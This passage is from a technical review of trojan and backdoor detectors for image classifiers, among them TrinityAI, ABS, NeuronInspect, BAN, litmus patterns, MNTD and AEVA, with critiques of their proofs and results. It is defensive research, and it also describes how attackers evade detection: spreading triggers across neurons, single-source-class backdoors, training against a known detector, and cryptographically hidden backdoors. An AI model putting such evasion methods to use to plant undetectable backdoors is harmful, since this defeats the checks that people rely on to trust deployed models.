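The true class scores 8.5 in both networks. In the trojaned network, the target class scores 2.8, and neuron 3 has the highest attribution towards it despite being the least active. TrinityAI raises neuron 3's activation to 6, twice the largest activation in the layer. This increases the target's score to 24.8 and leaves the true class at 8.5, so changing a single neuron flips the prediction to the target.

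In the clean network, neuron 1 has the highest attribution. Raising it to 6 gives the candidate class a score of 5.35 and the true class a score of 14.5, because the neuron supports the true class more strongly. Even when all four neurons are at 6, the network still predicts the true class, which scores 21 against 15.6 for the candidate.

In general, raising neuron $i$ from $z_i$ to a level $v$ changes the prediction from the true class $c$ to $k$ if

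$$(v-z_i)(w_{ki}-w_{ci}) > f_c(x)-f_k(x)$$

For neuron 3 in the trojaned network, the left side is 5.5 times 4, or 22, which is well above the true class's lead of 5.7. The ranking doesn't use $w_{ci}$, the neuron's weight to the true class, so the top-ranked neuron isn't always the one that would reduce that lead the most. The level $v$ also matters, because raising neuron 3 alone above about 7.1 would flip the prediction even in the clean network. Sikka and colleagues use twice the largest activation throughout and don't compare it with other levels.

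Only the early part of a curve is useful. Once every neuron is at the same level, the last layer receives the same input for every image, so the network gives them all the same class. With equal numbers of images per class, accuracy then ends at 20% for a network with five classes and 4% for one with 25, whether or not the network contains a trojan.

### Turning the curves into a probability

Sikka and colleagues train a small neural network to detect trojans from the curves. They say that a simpler method, picking the class with the steepest curve and applying a cut-off, doesn't carry over between networks with different designs and numbers of classes. The small network processes each curve separately as a series, using either a convolutional network or a transformer, and produces a list of features for each class. It then keeps the largest value of each feature across the classes and passes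 these values to a final layer that gives the probability of a trojan.

The largest value of each feature doesn't depend on the order of the classes, and adding a class with smaller values doesn't change it. If three classes have the features (0.1, 0.7), (0.9, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.4), the result is (0.9, 0.7) in any order, and a fourth class with (0.2, 0.1) leaves it unchanged. One suspicious class is therefore enough to raise the score, which suits a backdoor with a single target. However, a clean network with 25 classes has more chances to produce an unusual curve than one with five, much as the outlier rule in Neural Cleanse has more chances to raise a false alarm with more classes.

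This last step needs reference networks. The team trained the encoder on 80% of each collection (800 of the 1,000 networks in round 1) and averaged the outputs of five copies to reduce the noise from such a small training set. TrinityAI therefore needs about as many reference networks as Cassandra, although it computes its curves from the suspect network and a few clean images.

### Whether ghost neurons fire on clean images

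The ranking works only if the trigger's neurons are somewhat active without the trigger. Sikka and colleagues argue that they are, because these neurons are polysemantic, meaning each responds to several unrelated patterns. In one trojaned network, they found that neurons with high attributions towards the target on triggered images also had high attributions on clean ones. A heatmap showed one of these neurons responding to both the trigger and ordinary parts of the image. They say clean images reproduce the true ranking "within some error margin", but don't say how large that margin is. A single network also can't show how common the overlap is.

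There is also evidence against it. In their road-sign network, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. A neuron whose activation is zero on clean images has an attribution of zero, however large its weight. If neuron 3 in the example had an activation of 0 instead of 0.5, it would drop from the top of the trojaned network's ranking to the bottom. The prediction then wouldn't change until the tester had excited all four neurons. Ranking neurons by weight alone would still put neuron 3 first, and wouldn't require any images. Gu and colleagues looked at the last convolutional layer of an object detector, so their finding may not apply to the penultimate layers of the TrojAI classifiers. But TrinityAI would miss a backdoor whose neurons were active only when the trigger was present.

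### What the concentration theorem proves

Sikka and colleagues support their approach with a theorem that training a robust trojan concentrates attributions on a small set of features that encode the trigger. A trojan is robust here if it still works after a small worst-case change to the triggered image.

The proof looks only at the last layer of a network with two classes, $c=1$ and $c=-1$. The network's score is $w\cdot z$ and the loss is $g(-c\,w\cdot z)$, where $g$ never decreases, so the loss is lower when the score has the right sign and a larger size. Suppose an adversary can change each feature by up to $\delta$. The worst choice moves every feature against its weight, which lowers $c\,w\cdot z$ by $\delta\sum_i |w_i|$. The average training step for weight $i$ is then

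$$\Delta_i=\mathbb{E}\big[\,g'\,\big(c\,z_i-\delta\,\operatorname{sgn}(w_i)\big)\big]$$

where $g'$ is the slope of the loss. The term $c\,z_i$ strengthens a weight whose feature predicts the class, while the $\delta$ term pulls every weight towards zero by the same amount. Suppose three features with positive weights have average strengths $c\,z_i$ of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, and $g'$ is 1. With $\delta=0.2$ the steps are 0.7, 0.1 and −0.1, so only the weakest feature shrinks. With $\delta=0.4$ they are 0.5, −0.1 and −0.3, and only the strongest feature still grows. A more robust trojan therefore relies on fewer features.

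This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't prove enough for the detector. The theorem treats the last-layer weights as the attributions, whereas TrinityAI ranks neurons by an attribution that also depends on their activations. The theorem therefore can't establish that ghost neurons stand out on clean images, which Sikka and colleagues present only as an observation. Robust training also doesn't concentrate the trigger in fewer features when those features are equally strong. If ten features encode the trigger, each with a strength of 0.9, all ten get the same step and the trigger stays spread over them.

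The theorem also doesn't cover clean networks, which a detector has to tell apart from trojaned ones. In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018) proved a result of the same form for any adversarially trained one-layer classifier, with no backdoor involved. They also require the loss to be convex and the features in question to be independent of the rest given the class, conditions that Sikka and colleagues leave out. Without such conditions, a feature's average strength doesn't determine whether its weight shrinks, because $g'$ varies with the features from image to image.

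Chalasani and colleagues saw the same effect in ordinary deep networks. They measured how concentrated the attributions were with the Gini index, which is 0 when all features have equal attributions and close to 1 when a few have nearly all the attribution. Adversarial training raised the index by 0.06 on both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and by 0.08 on CIFAR-10. These were attributions to pixels, not to neurons in the penultimate layer, so they don't directly contradict the idea of ghost neurons, but they suggest that adversarial training normally concentrates attributions. In TrojAI's round 3, NIST adversarially trained both the clean and the trojaned networks, so any such concentration should appear in both.

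### Which backdoors TrinityAI finds

Sikka and colleagues divided the TrojAI networks into equal-sized groups to find out how an attacker could evade the detector. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the AUC over five random splits of each group. The results by network design come from round 1 and the rest from round 2.

| Condition | Value | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Source classes | One | 0.55 ± 0.06 |
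| | Two | 0.63 ± 0.04 |
| | All | 0.95 ± 0.02 |
| Trigger | Polygon | 0.83 ± 0.03 |
| | Filter | 0.65 ± 0.04 |
| Poisoned share | At least 29% | 0.78 ± 0.05 |
| | Below 29% | 0.62 ± 0.06 |
| Network design | InceptionV3 | 0.95 ± 0.03 |
| | ResNet50 | 0.92 ± 0.05 |
| | DenseNet121 | 0.86 ± 0.06 |
| | All three | 0.88 ± 0.08 |

The number of source classes affects detection the most by far. TrinityAI detects backdoors that work on every class very well, but when a backdoor has only one source class, its results can't be distinguished from guessing, given the variation between splits. Sikka and colleagues say that the shortcut to the target becomes more visible as the attacker poisons more classes.

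The structure of the test suggests a more specific explanation. A network with one source class has to combine two signals, one for the trigger and one for the source class. If it combines them before the penultimate layer, the resulting neuron is mostly inactive on clean images and gets a low rank. If it combines them in the last layer, exciting the trigger's neuron changes the predictions only for images of the source class, which reduces accuracy by at most 20% in a network with five classes and 4% in one with 25. Either way, the curve for the target class has no steep drop. Measuring accuracy separately for each pair of source and target classes, as Xiang and colleagues do with perturbations, would address the second case but not the first.

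The weak result on filters is more surprising, since TrinityAI analyzes neurons and makes no assumption about the trigger's shape. Sikka and colleagues say the trigger neurons are harder to find because a filter covers the whole image. But FeatureRE found most filter backdoors by changing only a small share of a network's features, so a filter backdoor can be concentrated in a small part of the network. The problem may instead be TrinityAI's ranking or its encoder. Sikka and colleagues also blame filters for TrinityAI's lower scores on round 2 than on round 1. But round 2 also introduced backdoors with one or two source classes, and judging by the table, these probably lowered the scores at least as much.

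The differences in the detector's results between network designs are too small to interpret. Sikka and colleagues say that the detector did worst on the mixture of all three designs, but its AUC was lower on DenseNet121 alone, and the gap between the two AUCs is smaller than the variation in either.

In rounds 1 and 2, which had no adversarial training, multiplying gradient by activation gave an AUC 0.01 higher than integrated gradients with either encoder. In round 3, which had adversarially trained networks, integrated gradients was ahead by 0.06 with the transformer and 0.04 with the convolutional encoder. Sikka and colleagues conclude that the simpler method is worse at finding ghost neurons in adversarially trained networks. This is hard to reconcile with how the last layer computes class scores. When a class score is a weighted sum of activations, its gradient is constant, so averaging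 it along a path from zero changes nothing, and the two methods give identical attributions. They can differ if the path starts from another baseline, or if the tester attributes the final probability instead of the raw score, but the paper doesn't specify either choice. The standard deviations were about 0.03 to 0.04, so part of the gap could also be chance.

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

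A year earlier, *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) had already introduced a way to expose backdoors by exciting neurons. The method, artificial brain stimulation, is named after the medical practice of applying a current to parts of the brain and observing the response. ABS stimulates each neuron regardless of its activation on clean images, so it can find a trigger neuron that is inactive without the trigger.

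ABS runs a clean image through the network, holds the other neurons in a layer at their observed values, and varies the activation $a$ of one neuron. It records the score $Z_t(a)$ of every class $t$. In a ReLU network, each $Z_t$ is piecewise linear. ABS could compute these functions exactly, but the number of segments can grow exponentially with the number of layers, and an exact scan of a large network took hours. It therefore samples $a$ and adds points wherever three neighbouring samples aren't roughly in line.

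The neuron's lift for class $t$ is the smallest rise in that class's score over the available images of other classes:

$$\text{lift}_t=\min_{x\notin t}\Big[\max_a Z_t(a)-Z_t(a_x)\Big]$$

Here $a_x$ is the neuron's normal activation on image $x$. Taking the smallest rise removes neurons that lift a class on only some images. ABS then ranks neurons by the gap between each neuron's largest and second-largest lifts. Suppose one neuron lifts "aeroplane" by 12 and "ship" by 11, and another lifts "aeroplane" by 9 and no other class by more than 1. The second neuron is more suspicious because its gap is at least 8, compared with 1 for the first. The first neuron probably represents something aeroplanes and ships have in common.

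A large lift might occur only at an activation that no real input could produce, and TrinityAI doesn't check for this. ABS takes the ten most suspicious neurons and tries to build a trigger for each. It searches for a small patch that strongly activates the chosen neuron while changing the other neurons in the layer as little as possible. Liu and colleagues expect this search to fail in most clean networks, where neurons respond to overlapping parts of the image and are hard to activate separately. ABS looks for filter triggers by replacing the patch with a simple transformation that computes each new pixel from the old one and the largest, smallest and average values around it.

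They tested ABS on 177 trojaned and 144 clean networks, usually with one image per class. For the networks that they trojaned themselves, including those with filters, the recovered triggers worked on 90% to 100% of held-out images. For trojaned networks from other teams, the range was 77% to 100%. Clean networks usually had much lower rates, but two of the 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks of one design reached 80%. The "triggers" recovered from those two looked like deer antlers, which appear in most of the dataset's pictures of deer, so a natural feature can evidently work almost as well as a planted trigger.

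The summary of the ABS paper describes its main results as detection rates above 90% in most cases, but the figures are success rates of recovered triggers. Liu and colleagues report these because a final verdict depends on the settings. The distinction matters to a tester because the rate for clean networks reached 80% for some combinations of design and dataset and 33% for another. Liu and colleagues classify a network as trojaned if a suspicious neuron's rate is an outlier compared with those of 100 randomly chosen neurons from the same network. ABS therefore doesn't need a trained classifier, and it gives the tester a patch or filter to inspect.

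ABS also needs few images. By contrast, for patches covering 6% of a CIFAR-10 image, Neural Cleanse detected about 67% of the trojaned networks with all 50,000 training images, but 20% with one image per class.

The method assumes that the trigger works on every source class, so it misses backdoors that work only on some classes, as TrinityAI does. It also assumes that a single neuron is enough to raise the target's score. An attacker could violate this second assumption by spreading the trigger over several neurons that each have little effect alone. ABS could test groups of neurons, but a layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs, and far more groups of three. TrinityAI can avoid testing every combination because it ranks the neurons for each class and excites larger and larger groups in that order, but this works only if the order is right.

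### Measuring saliency maps

Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava (2019) had already used methods for explaining predictions to detect trojaned networks in *NeuronInspect*, although Sikka and colleagues describe their own paper as the first to connect the two. Both methods use clean images and classes that the network didn't predict. The more specific idea of ranking neurons by counterfactual attribution and then exciting them appears to originate with TrinityAI. Huang and colleagues claim to be the first to detect backdoors effectively without triggered images or a reconstructed trigger.

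NeuronInspect computes a saliency map for each class, which shows how strongly each pixel would raise that class's raw score. It uses the gradient with respect to the pixels and discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, to concentrate on evidence in favour of the class. If the class is the attacker's target, the map should highlight the trigger's usual position even on a clean image. Three measurements test for this, and all three should be unusually low for the target class:

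- The total of the map's absolute values is low when only a small area is highlighted. Huang and colleagues call this measurement sparseness and describe the target's map as the "least sparse", although in ordinary usage such a map is very sparse.
- The total difference between each pixel and its neighbours is low when the highlighted pixels form a smooth block instead of scattered dots.
- The disagreement between maps from different images is low when the same area is highlighted every time.

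To measure disagreement, NeuronInspect turns each map into zeros and ones and combines the maps with exclusive or, which gives 1 where two maps differ and 0 where they agree. As written in the paper, the formula works only for two maps. Combining three identical maps gives back the same map, so perfect agreement doesn't produce a score of zero. Comparing the maps in pairs avoids this problem.

NeuronInspect adds up the three measurements with fixed weights and applies the same median-based outlier rule as Neural Cleanse. Huang and colleagues tested it on 20 trojaned networks for 43 kinds of traffic sign, with patches from 6 by 6 to 14 by 14 pixels. It identified the correct target in all 20, always with an anomaly index above 3. Neural Cleanse identified the correct target in 13 and failed on all the networks with the largest patches. NeuronInspect doesn't reconstruct the patch, so large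 patches are no harder for it to detect. It also barely detected a faint trigger covering the whole image, with an index of 2.24, compared with 1.44 for Neural Cleanse. On a traffic-sign network, NeuronInspect took 54 seconds and Neural Cleanse took 557.

The results include only one clean network for each of the two datasets, so the number of false alarms is unknown. The clean digit network had an index of 1.77, not far below the cut-off of 2. On one trojaned traffic-sign network, the index was 4.03 for the combined score but only 1.73 for sparseness and 1.36 for smoothness. Disagreement alone gave 2.9, but it also wrongly flagged two other classes. The result therefore depends heavily on how the measures are combined, and Huang and colleagues used different weights for digits and for traffic signs. A tester with a new kind of network would need some known examples to choose the weights.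 All the patches were also in a fixed position, which makes it easy for the maps to agree. TrojAI's polygons vary in position, so a map for such a network may have no single area to highlight.

### Adding noise to every neuron

Some newer work disturbs all of a network's neurons at once instead of looking for a few suspicious ones. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, search for small relative changes to each neuron's weights and bias that do the most damage to accuracy on clean images:

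$$\max_{|\delta|,\,|\xi|\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_{x}\ell\big(f(x;\,(1+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b),\,y\big)$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the network's weights and biases, $\delta$ and $\xi$ are the changes, and $y$ is the correct class of image $x$. The tester solves this with projected gradient descent, as for a perturbation of pixels. In a clean network, the mistakes should be spread over many classes. In a trojaned network, the easiest way to cause mistakes is often to activate the backdoor, so the mistakes should be concentrated in the target class.

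The result varied considerably between runs, so Xu and colleagues added a second step. They split the features of the last layer before the classifier into those needed for normal predictions and the rest. Writing the network as $f(x)=h(g(x))$, they look for a mask $m$ that solves

$$\min_m\;\sum_x\Big[\ell\big(h(m\odot g(x)),y\big)-\ell\big(h((1-m)\odot g(x)),y\big)\Big]+\lambda\sum_i m_i$$

The features under the mask should classify images correctly, and the remaining features should misclassify them. BAN then applies the noise, keeps only the remaining features, and flags the network as trojaned if the predictions concentrate in one class.

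The penalty $\lambda$ was essential. An earlier detector, BTI-DBF, used the same split without a penalty, so its mask could cover almost every feature. On one network design, it found only 5 of 20 backdoors with patch triggers and none of 20 whose trigger was a faint picture blended into the image. Adding the penalty raised these numbers to 18 and 20.

In the main experiment, each row of the table covers 60 CIFAR-10 networks, 20 from each of three designs. It shows how many of them each detector classified as trojaned, using the improved BTI-DBF.

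| Networks | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | BTI-DBF, improved | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Patch | 56 | 46 | 53 | 59 |
| Blended picture | 59 | 48 | 55 | 55 |
| Warped image | 34 | 47 | 48 | 59 |
| A different trigger for each image | 0 | 37 | 54 | 59 |
| Reduced colours | 9 | 33 | 50 | 58 |

BAN classified 97% of the networks correctly and had no false alarms. FeatureRE's accuracy was 73%, well below the 93% its designers reported, so its performance depends heavily on the networks or the settings. Neural Cleanse, the oldest of these detectors, found more of the patches and blended pictures than FeatureRE or BTI-DBF, and flagged none of the clean networks.

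Xu and colleagues attribute this to differences in how clearly a trigger shows up in the features. For a network with a patch trigger, the mask totaled about 2,260 out of a possible 8,192, and the remaining features still classified images well, with a loss of 0.26. The backdoor therefore didn't separate cleanly from normal features. TrinityAI could have the same problem, because it also relies on the backdoor standing out late in the network, and most of TrojAI's early triggers were patches.

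For networks trojaned by warping images, the mask left out about a tenth of the features, and those gave a loss of 2.34. This is close to $\ln 10$, or 2.30, the loss of a network that gives each of ten classes the same probability. Xu and colleagues take such high values as a sign of prominent backdoor features, but this one may only mean that the leftover features carry little information about the true class. They offer much the same explanation for the high loss of the patch network when the mask has no penalty. The evidence for backdoor features is stronger with the trigger that reduces colours, because its loss of 2.80 is higher than equal probabilities would give, so the leftover features must favour wrong classes.

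BAN needs about 500 images for CIFAR-10, more than ABS needs, but its running time grows slowly because it doesn't search class by class. It took 56 seconds on a ten-class network and 19 minutes on one with 200 classes and larger images, where the original BTI-DBF took 97 minutes. Xu and colleagues report that BAN detects SSDT, a backdoor that works only on images of chosen source classes and uses a different trigger for each image. Neural Cleanse detected none of the 20 networks with this backdoor.

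## Detecting trojans from queries alone

A company that sells predictions through an online service usually keeps the network's weights private, so its customers can only send images and read the outputs. Measuring a gradient one pixel at a time takes far too many queries, so query-only detectors use methods that need fewer queries to find inputs that reveal a trojan. Some design the inputs on other networks whose weights the tester has. Others send randomly changed images to the suspect network and estimate a rough gradient from the outputs. Most detectors need the network to return a score for each class, but a few need only the predicted label.

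### Learning test images on reference networks

Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, train up to ten images to which trojaned and clean networks respond differently. The tester sends these patterns to the suspect and feeds the resulting scores to a classifier. Training solves

$$\min_{z_1,\dots,z_M,\,h}\;\sum_{n}\ell\Big(h\big(f_n(z_1),\dots,f_n(z_M)\big),\,y_n\Big)+\lambda\sum_{m=1}^{M} R(z_m)$$

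$f_n(z_m)$ is the vector of raw class scores that reference network $n$ gives to pattern $z_m$, and $y_n$ is 1 if that network is trojaned and 0 if it is clean. The classifier $h$ takes all of a network's scores as input, which is 100 numbers for ten patterns and ten classes. The penalty $R$ grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels, which keeps the patterns smooth. Gradient descent adjusts the patterns and the classifier at the same time. This requires gradients through the reference networks but not through the suspect network, which only has to process the ten patterns.

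Kolouri and colleagues trained between 1,000 and 2,000 networks for each dataset and design, about half of them trojaned. They used 50% to 80% of these networks to learn the patterns and tested on the rest. The triggers in the test networks did not appear in the training networks. The table gives the AUC for different numbers of learned patterns. It also gives the AUC for ten images of random noise, with a classifier trained the same way.

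| Networks | Ten noise images | One pattern | Five patterns | Ten patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs, VGG design | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet design | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Every backdoor in these tests had one source class, and TrinityAI detected backdoors of that kind barely better than chance. Litmus patterns don't depend on a trigger that works on every image, because the classifier only needs trojaned networks to give slightly unusual scores, even if the predicted class stays the same. For traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet, the test networks used pairs of source and target classes that were absent from training, so the classifier can't have just memorised the pairs.

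Trojans were easy to detect in the digit networks, where even a single noise image gave an AUC of 0.94. The training data for these networks contained half as many poisoned images as clean ones, or possibly an equal number (the paper gives a ratio of 50%). When Kolouri and colleagues reduced the ratio to 1%, detection with noise images fell to about 60%, while detection with five learned patterns stayed above 95%.

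Kolouri and colleagues suggest that each pattern becomes a collage of many possible triggers, and that a trojaned network responds to whichever piece resembles its own trigger. If so, detection should get worse when the triggers change, and it did somewhat. Patterns learned on traffic-sign networks with 7-by-7-pixel triggers had an AUC of 0.83 on networks with 5-by-5 triggers, and the reverse gave 0.80. The patterns also worked on networks with randomly varied depths and widths, though less well when the tested network belonged to a different architecture family.

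### Making varied reference networks from little data

A buyer may have too little data to train a thousand good networks. In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) present MNTD, which can use less accurate ones. They gave the defender 2% of the original training data and the attacker 50%. On CIFAR-10, the defender's reference networks were only 39% accurate, compared with 61% for the networks under test.

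The trojaned reference networks need varied backdoors, because the tester doesn't know what the attacker did. MNTD draws a random mask $m$, pattern $u$, transparency $\alpha$ and target class for each one, and makes the triggered images as

$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\big((1-\alpha)\,u+\alpha x\big)$$

A small mask with $\alpha=0$ gives an opaque patch. A mask that covers the whole image with $\alpha=0.9$ gives a faint overlay, so the resulting image is 90% original and 10% pattern. The share of poisoned data also varies, between 5% and 50%. MNTD then jointly learns ten queries and a small neural network that classifies the resulting outputs, much like the litmus patterns method.

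With 2,048 trojaned and 2,048 clean reference networks, MNTD's AUC averaged 0.97 over nine combinations of task and attack. The tasks covered images, spoken commands, electricity use and film reviews. Film reviews gave the lowest AUC, 0.89, and for them MNTD needs more than ordinary query access, because a typical text service accepts only words. Gradient descent can't adjust words smoothly, so MNTD sends its queries to the network's embedding layer, which turns words into lists of numbers.

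MNTD took about 14 hours to train its reference networks and classifier, and then less than 3 milliseconds to test each suspect network. Neural Cleanse took 57 seconds per network on the same task. A tester would have to check about 860 networks for that task before MNTD saved time overall. Xu, Wang and colleagues found that 256 reference networks gave good results, which would cut the preparation to under an hour.

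The varied triggers helped MNTD recognise backdoors it hadn't seen in training. Its AUC was at least 0.98 when every source class had a different target, even though each reference network had a single target. The AUC was at least 0.93 for two attacks that alter an existing network instead of poisoning its original training data. Replacing the defender's CIFAR-10 images with similar pictures from Tiny ImageNet lowered the AUC from 0.92 to 0.83 for patches and from 0.95 to 0.94 for blended triggers.

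MNTD did worse on unfamiliar network designs. Using networks that distinguish dogs from cats, Xu, Wang and colleagues trained it on five designs and tested it on a sixth, and the AUC was between 0.81 and 0.90. Each figure is based on 16 trojaned and 16 clean networks, too few to show which designs are hardest. The number of classes is a stricter limit for both MNTD and litmus patterns. Their classifiers take a fixed number of scores, so a detector trained on ten-class networks can't be reused on a 25-class network.

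An attacker who knows the queries and the classifier can defeat either detector by adding its output to the training loss, so that the network learns to look clean while it learns the trigger. This got past litmus patterns and the ordinary version of MNTD. Xu, Wang and colleagues responded with a version of MNTD that draws the classifier's weights at random, keeps them fixed and tunes only the queries. The attacker can still train against a different random classifier, but doesn't know which one the tester will use. Under this attack, the detector's AUC averaged 0.89, with a low of 0.76 for blended triggers on CIFAR-10.

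### Whether DeepInspect is a query-only detector

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *DeepInspect*, set out to avoid both reference networks and clean images. They describe their detector as the first black-box one, and assume that the tester knows only the size of the input, the number of classes and the class scores. It has three steps:

1. Model inversion makes substitute images for each class, by changing an input until the suspect gives that class a high probability.
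2. A generator $G(z,t)$ learns to turn random noise $z$ and a candidate target class $t$ into a trigger. Its loss rewards triggers that send the substitute images to $t$ and penalises large ones.
3. An outlier rule based on the median flags a class whose triggers are unusually small, much as in Neural Cleanse.

One generator handles all the classes, which is an advantage on face-recognition networks with thousands of classes. For large images, Chen and colleagues have the generator work in a compressed version of the image space, because training it on full-size images took a lot of computation and was unstable.

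The trouble is in the second step. To improve the generator's weights $\varphi$, the tester needs to know how the loss $L$ changes with them. With $x'=x+G(z,t)$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \varphi}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial f}\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial x'}\cdot\frac{\partial G}{\partial \varphi}$$

The tester can compute the first factor from the suspect's scores and the last from the generator. The middle factor is the gradient of the suspect's scores with respect to its input. A tester without the weights would have to estimate this gradient, and Chen and colleagues describe no way to do so. Model inversion also uses gradient descent on the suspect. Training the generator as Chen and colleagues describe it requires information about the network's internals, although they argue that the method is black-box because recovering the trigger requires no such information.

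Later researchers disagree about whether DeepInspect is a black-box method. Xu, Wang and colleagues list it as one, while Guo, Li and Liu (2021), in *AEVA*, say that it needs the network's parameters and so isn't strictly black-box. DeepInspect's equations support Guo and colleagues. A tester without the parameters could in principle estimate the gradient, but would then need many queries for every update of the generator.

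Its results should therefore be grouped with those of white-box detectors. DeepInspect separated the trojaned networks from the clean ones without error on five benchmarks, with patches and watermarks covering 1% to 7% of the image. Chen and colleagues repeated each test ten times, but repeating a test on the same network is weak evidence of how well the detector would work on others.

### Estimating gradients from scores

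Unlike DeepInspect, B3D replaces the network's true gradients with estimates made from queries. *Black-Box Detection of Backdoor Attacks With Limited Information and Data* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduced it for networks offered as a service. According to Guo and colleagues, B3D searches for a small mask and pattern for each class and applies a median-based outlier rule, as Neural Cleanse does, but estimates the gradients using natural evolution strategies.

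This technique adds random changes to the current solution and measures how the loss responds. If $\theta$ stands for all the numbers that the search adjusts, a basic version of the estimate is

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}(\theta+\sigma\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i$$

where each $\epsilon_i$ is a list of random numbers and $\sigma$ sets the size of the change. Suppose the target class has a probability of 0.20, one random change to the pattern raises it to 0.23, and another lowers it to 0.19. The search then moves mostly in the direction of the first change and a little away from the second. The number of random changes doesn't have to match the number of pixels, but a small number gives a noisy direction and the search needs more steps.

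A search with 50 images, 50 random changes and 200 steps for each of ten classes would take 5 million queries, though a tester could use fewer images at each step. The tester also needs to see small differences in probability. If the service returned only the predicted label, all three versions of the pattern in the example might produce the same label.

### Estimating gradients from labels

AEVA, Guo and colleagues' detector, gets around this by moving each image to a place where small changes do alter the label. For each candidate target class, the tester takes an image from another class and blends it with an image of the target. A binary search over the proportions finds the point where the prediction is about to change. The tester then adds $N=200$ small random changes $u_i$ and sets $s_i$ to 1 if the network predicts the target and $-1$ if it doesn't. The estimated gradient is

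$$\hat g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i-\bar s)\,u_i$$

where $\bar s$ is the average of the $s_i$. Changes that lead to the target pull the estimate towards them, and the others push it away. Far from the boundary, all 200 labels would be the same, every $s_i-\bar s$ would be zero, and the tester would learn nothing about the direction.

The tester uses these estimates to find a perturbation that moves the image into the target class, with a penalty on its total size. AEVA then judges the perturbation by its largest single value after normalisation, whereas Neural Cleanse uses the total size. The perturbation should be spread over the image for a clean class, but concentrated on the trigger's pixels, with a sharp peak, for the attacker's target.

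Guo and colleagues prove a version of this for linear networks, where the perturbation always points along the weights, and the weights concentrate on the trigger's pixels as the number of poisoned images grows without limit. The proof provides little evidence about networks trained on 10% poisoned data, as in their experiments, so the main evidence for AEVA is experimental.

The peak from one image is a weak signal. In a CIFAR-10 network with a 4-by-4 patch, 47% of the peaks for the target class were no higher than the highest peak for clean classes. Guo and colleagues therefore take the largest peak from several images. They calculate that with six images, the probability that all six peaks for the target class fall in the clean range is $0.47^6$, or about 1%. This assumes that the peaks are independent, although they all come from one network. It also keeps the same cut-off, even though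 taking the largest of six peaks makes clean classes more likely to exceed it too. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a higher cut-off would require more images, and the full detector uses 40 per class.

The final score for a candidate target is the sum of the largest peaks from all the other classes. AEVA applies the median-based outlier rule with a cut-off of 4, twice the value in Neural Cleanse. This cut-off was chosen on a separate set of trojaned and clean networks, so a tester with a different kind of network might have to choose it again.

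For each dataset, Guo and colleagues tested AEVA on 240 trojaned and 240 clean networks. They counted a trojaned network as correctly detected only if AEVA flagged its target class and no other.

| Dataset | Classes | Trojaned networks correct | Clean networks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 91.7% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 96.7% | 97.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 96.7% | 99.2% |

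In the same team's tests, AEVA lost little accuracy by using labels alone. For patches on CIFAR-10, its AUC was 0.93, compared with 0.98 for Neural Cleanse. On Tiny ImageNet, AEVA scored 0.99 and Neural Cleanse 0.96. Tiny ImageNet has more classes, which probably helps the outlier rule.

Guo and colleagues' procedure needs many queries because, for each class, it runs a search on every image of every other class. Ten classes with 40 images each require 3,600 searches, and estimating just one gradient per search would take 720,000 queries. With 200 classes, it would take about 318 million. The binary searches and any further steps add to this. A tester who has a copy of the network on a device may be able to run this many queries, but a customer who pays for each one probably can't afford to.

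AEVA also has familiar limitations. On Tiny ImageNet, whose images are 64 by 64 pixels, it failed once the patch reached about 14 by 14. On CIFAR-10 it worked only when the attacker had fewer than three target classes. Guo and colleagues define a backdoor as something that works on any input, so their tests don't show how well AEVA detects a backdoor that works on only one source class. In that case only one of the peaks in the sum would reflect the trigger.

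They set aside faint triggers that cover the whole image, arguing that these make a network too fragile to be useful to an attacker. As evidence, they added weak random noise to clean CIFAR-10 images. A network with a faint full-image watermark as its trigger misclassified 67.8% of them, compared with 0.2% for a clean network. A tester could use this as a quick query-only check, but it wouldn't find ordinary patches so easily, since a network with a 4-by-4 watermark misclassified only 1.4% of the noisy images.

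### Searching without gradients

A tester can also search for triggers without gradients. *DeBackdoor* (2025) uses simulated annealing, which proposes a random change to the current trigger and keeps it if the result is better. It sometimes keeps a worse result too, with a probability that falls as the search goes on, so the search can leave a poor trigger early on and settle on a good one later. Because the method only compares results, the tester can score triggers by any measure computed from the model's responses to queries.

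*DeBackdoor* is meant for a tester who has a single network, limited data and no access to the weights. It returns the trigger it found, the target class and the attack success rate, which the tester can check by sending a few more triggered images. Its evaluation covered eight attacks, five network designs and five datasets, and the paper claims better performance than detectors with more access. Any such advantage would have to come from a better way of scoring candidate triggers, because a tester with the weights could run the same search.

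These searches also assume that a tester can find an input that triggers the backdoor. Cryptographic constructions can hide a backdoor so that no tester with realistic computing power can find such an input through queries.

### Transferring perturbations from a substitute network

*Attack To Defend* (Fares and Nandakumar, 2024) presents A2D, a detector that needs neither scores nor an estimated gradient. A2D is based on the same hypothesis as Cassandra, that trojaned networks are easier to fool. Instead of computing adversarial perturbations on the suspect network, as Cassandra does, A2D computes them on a substitute network and relies on them transferring to the suspect, as such perturbations often do between networks.

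The tester first trains the substitute on a small clean set, equal to 2% of the suspect's training data in the experiments. Fares and Nandakumar normally use a ResNet-18 for this, whatever the suspect's design. They measure a network's sensitivity to a set of perturbed images by the relative loss of accuracy:

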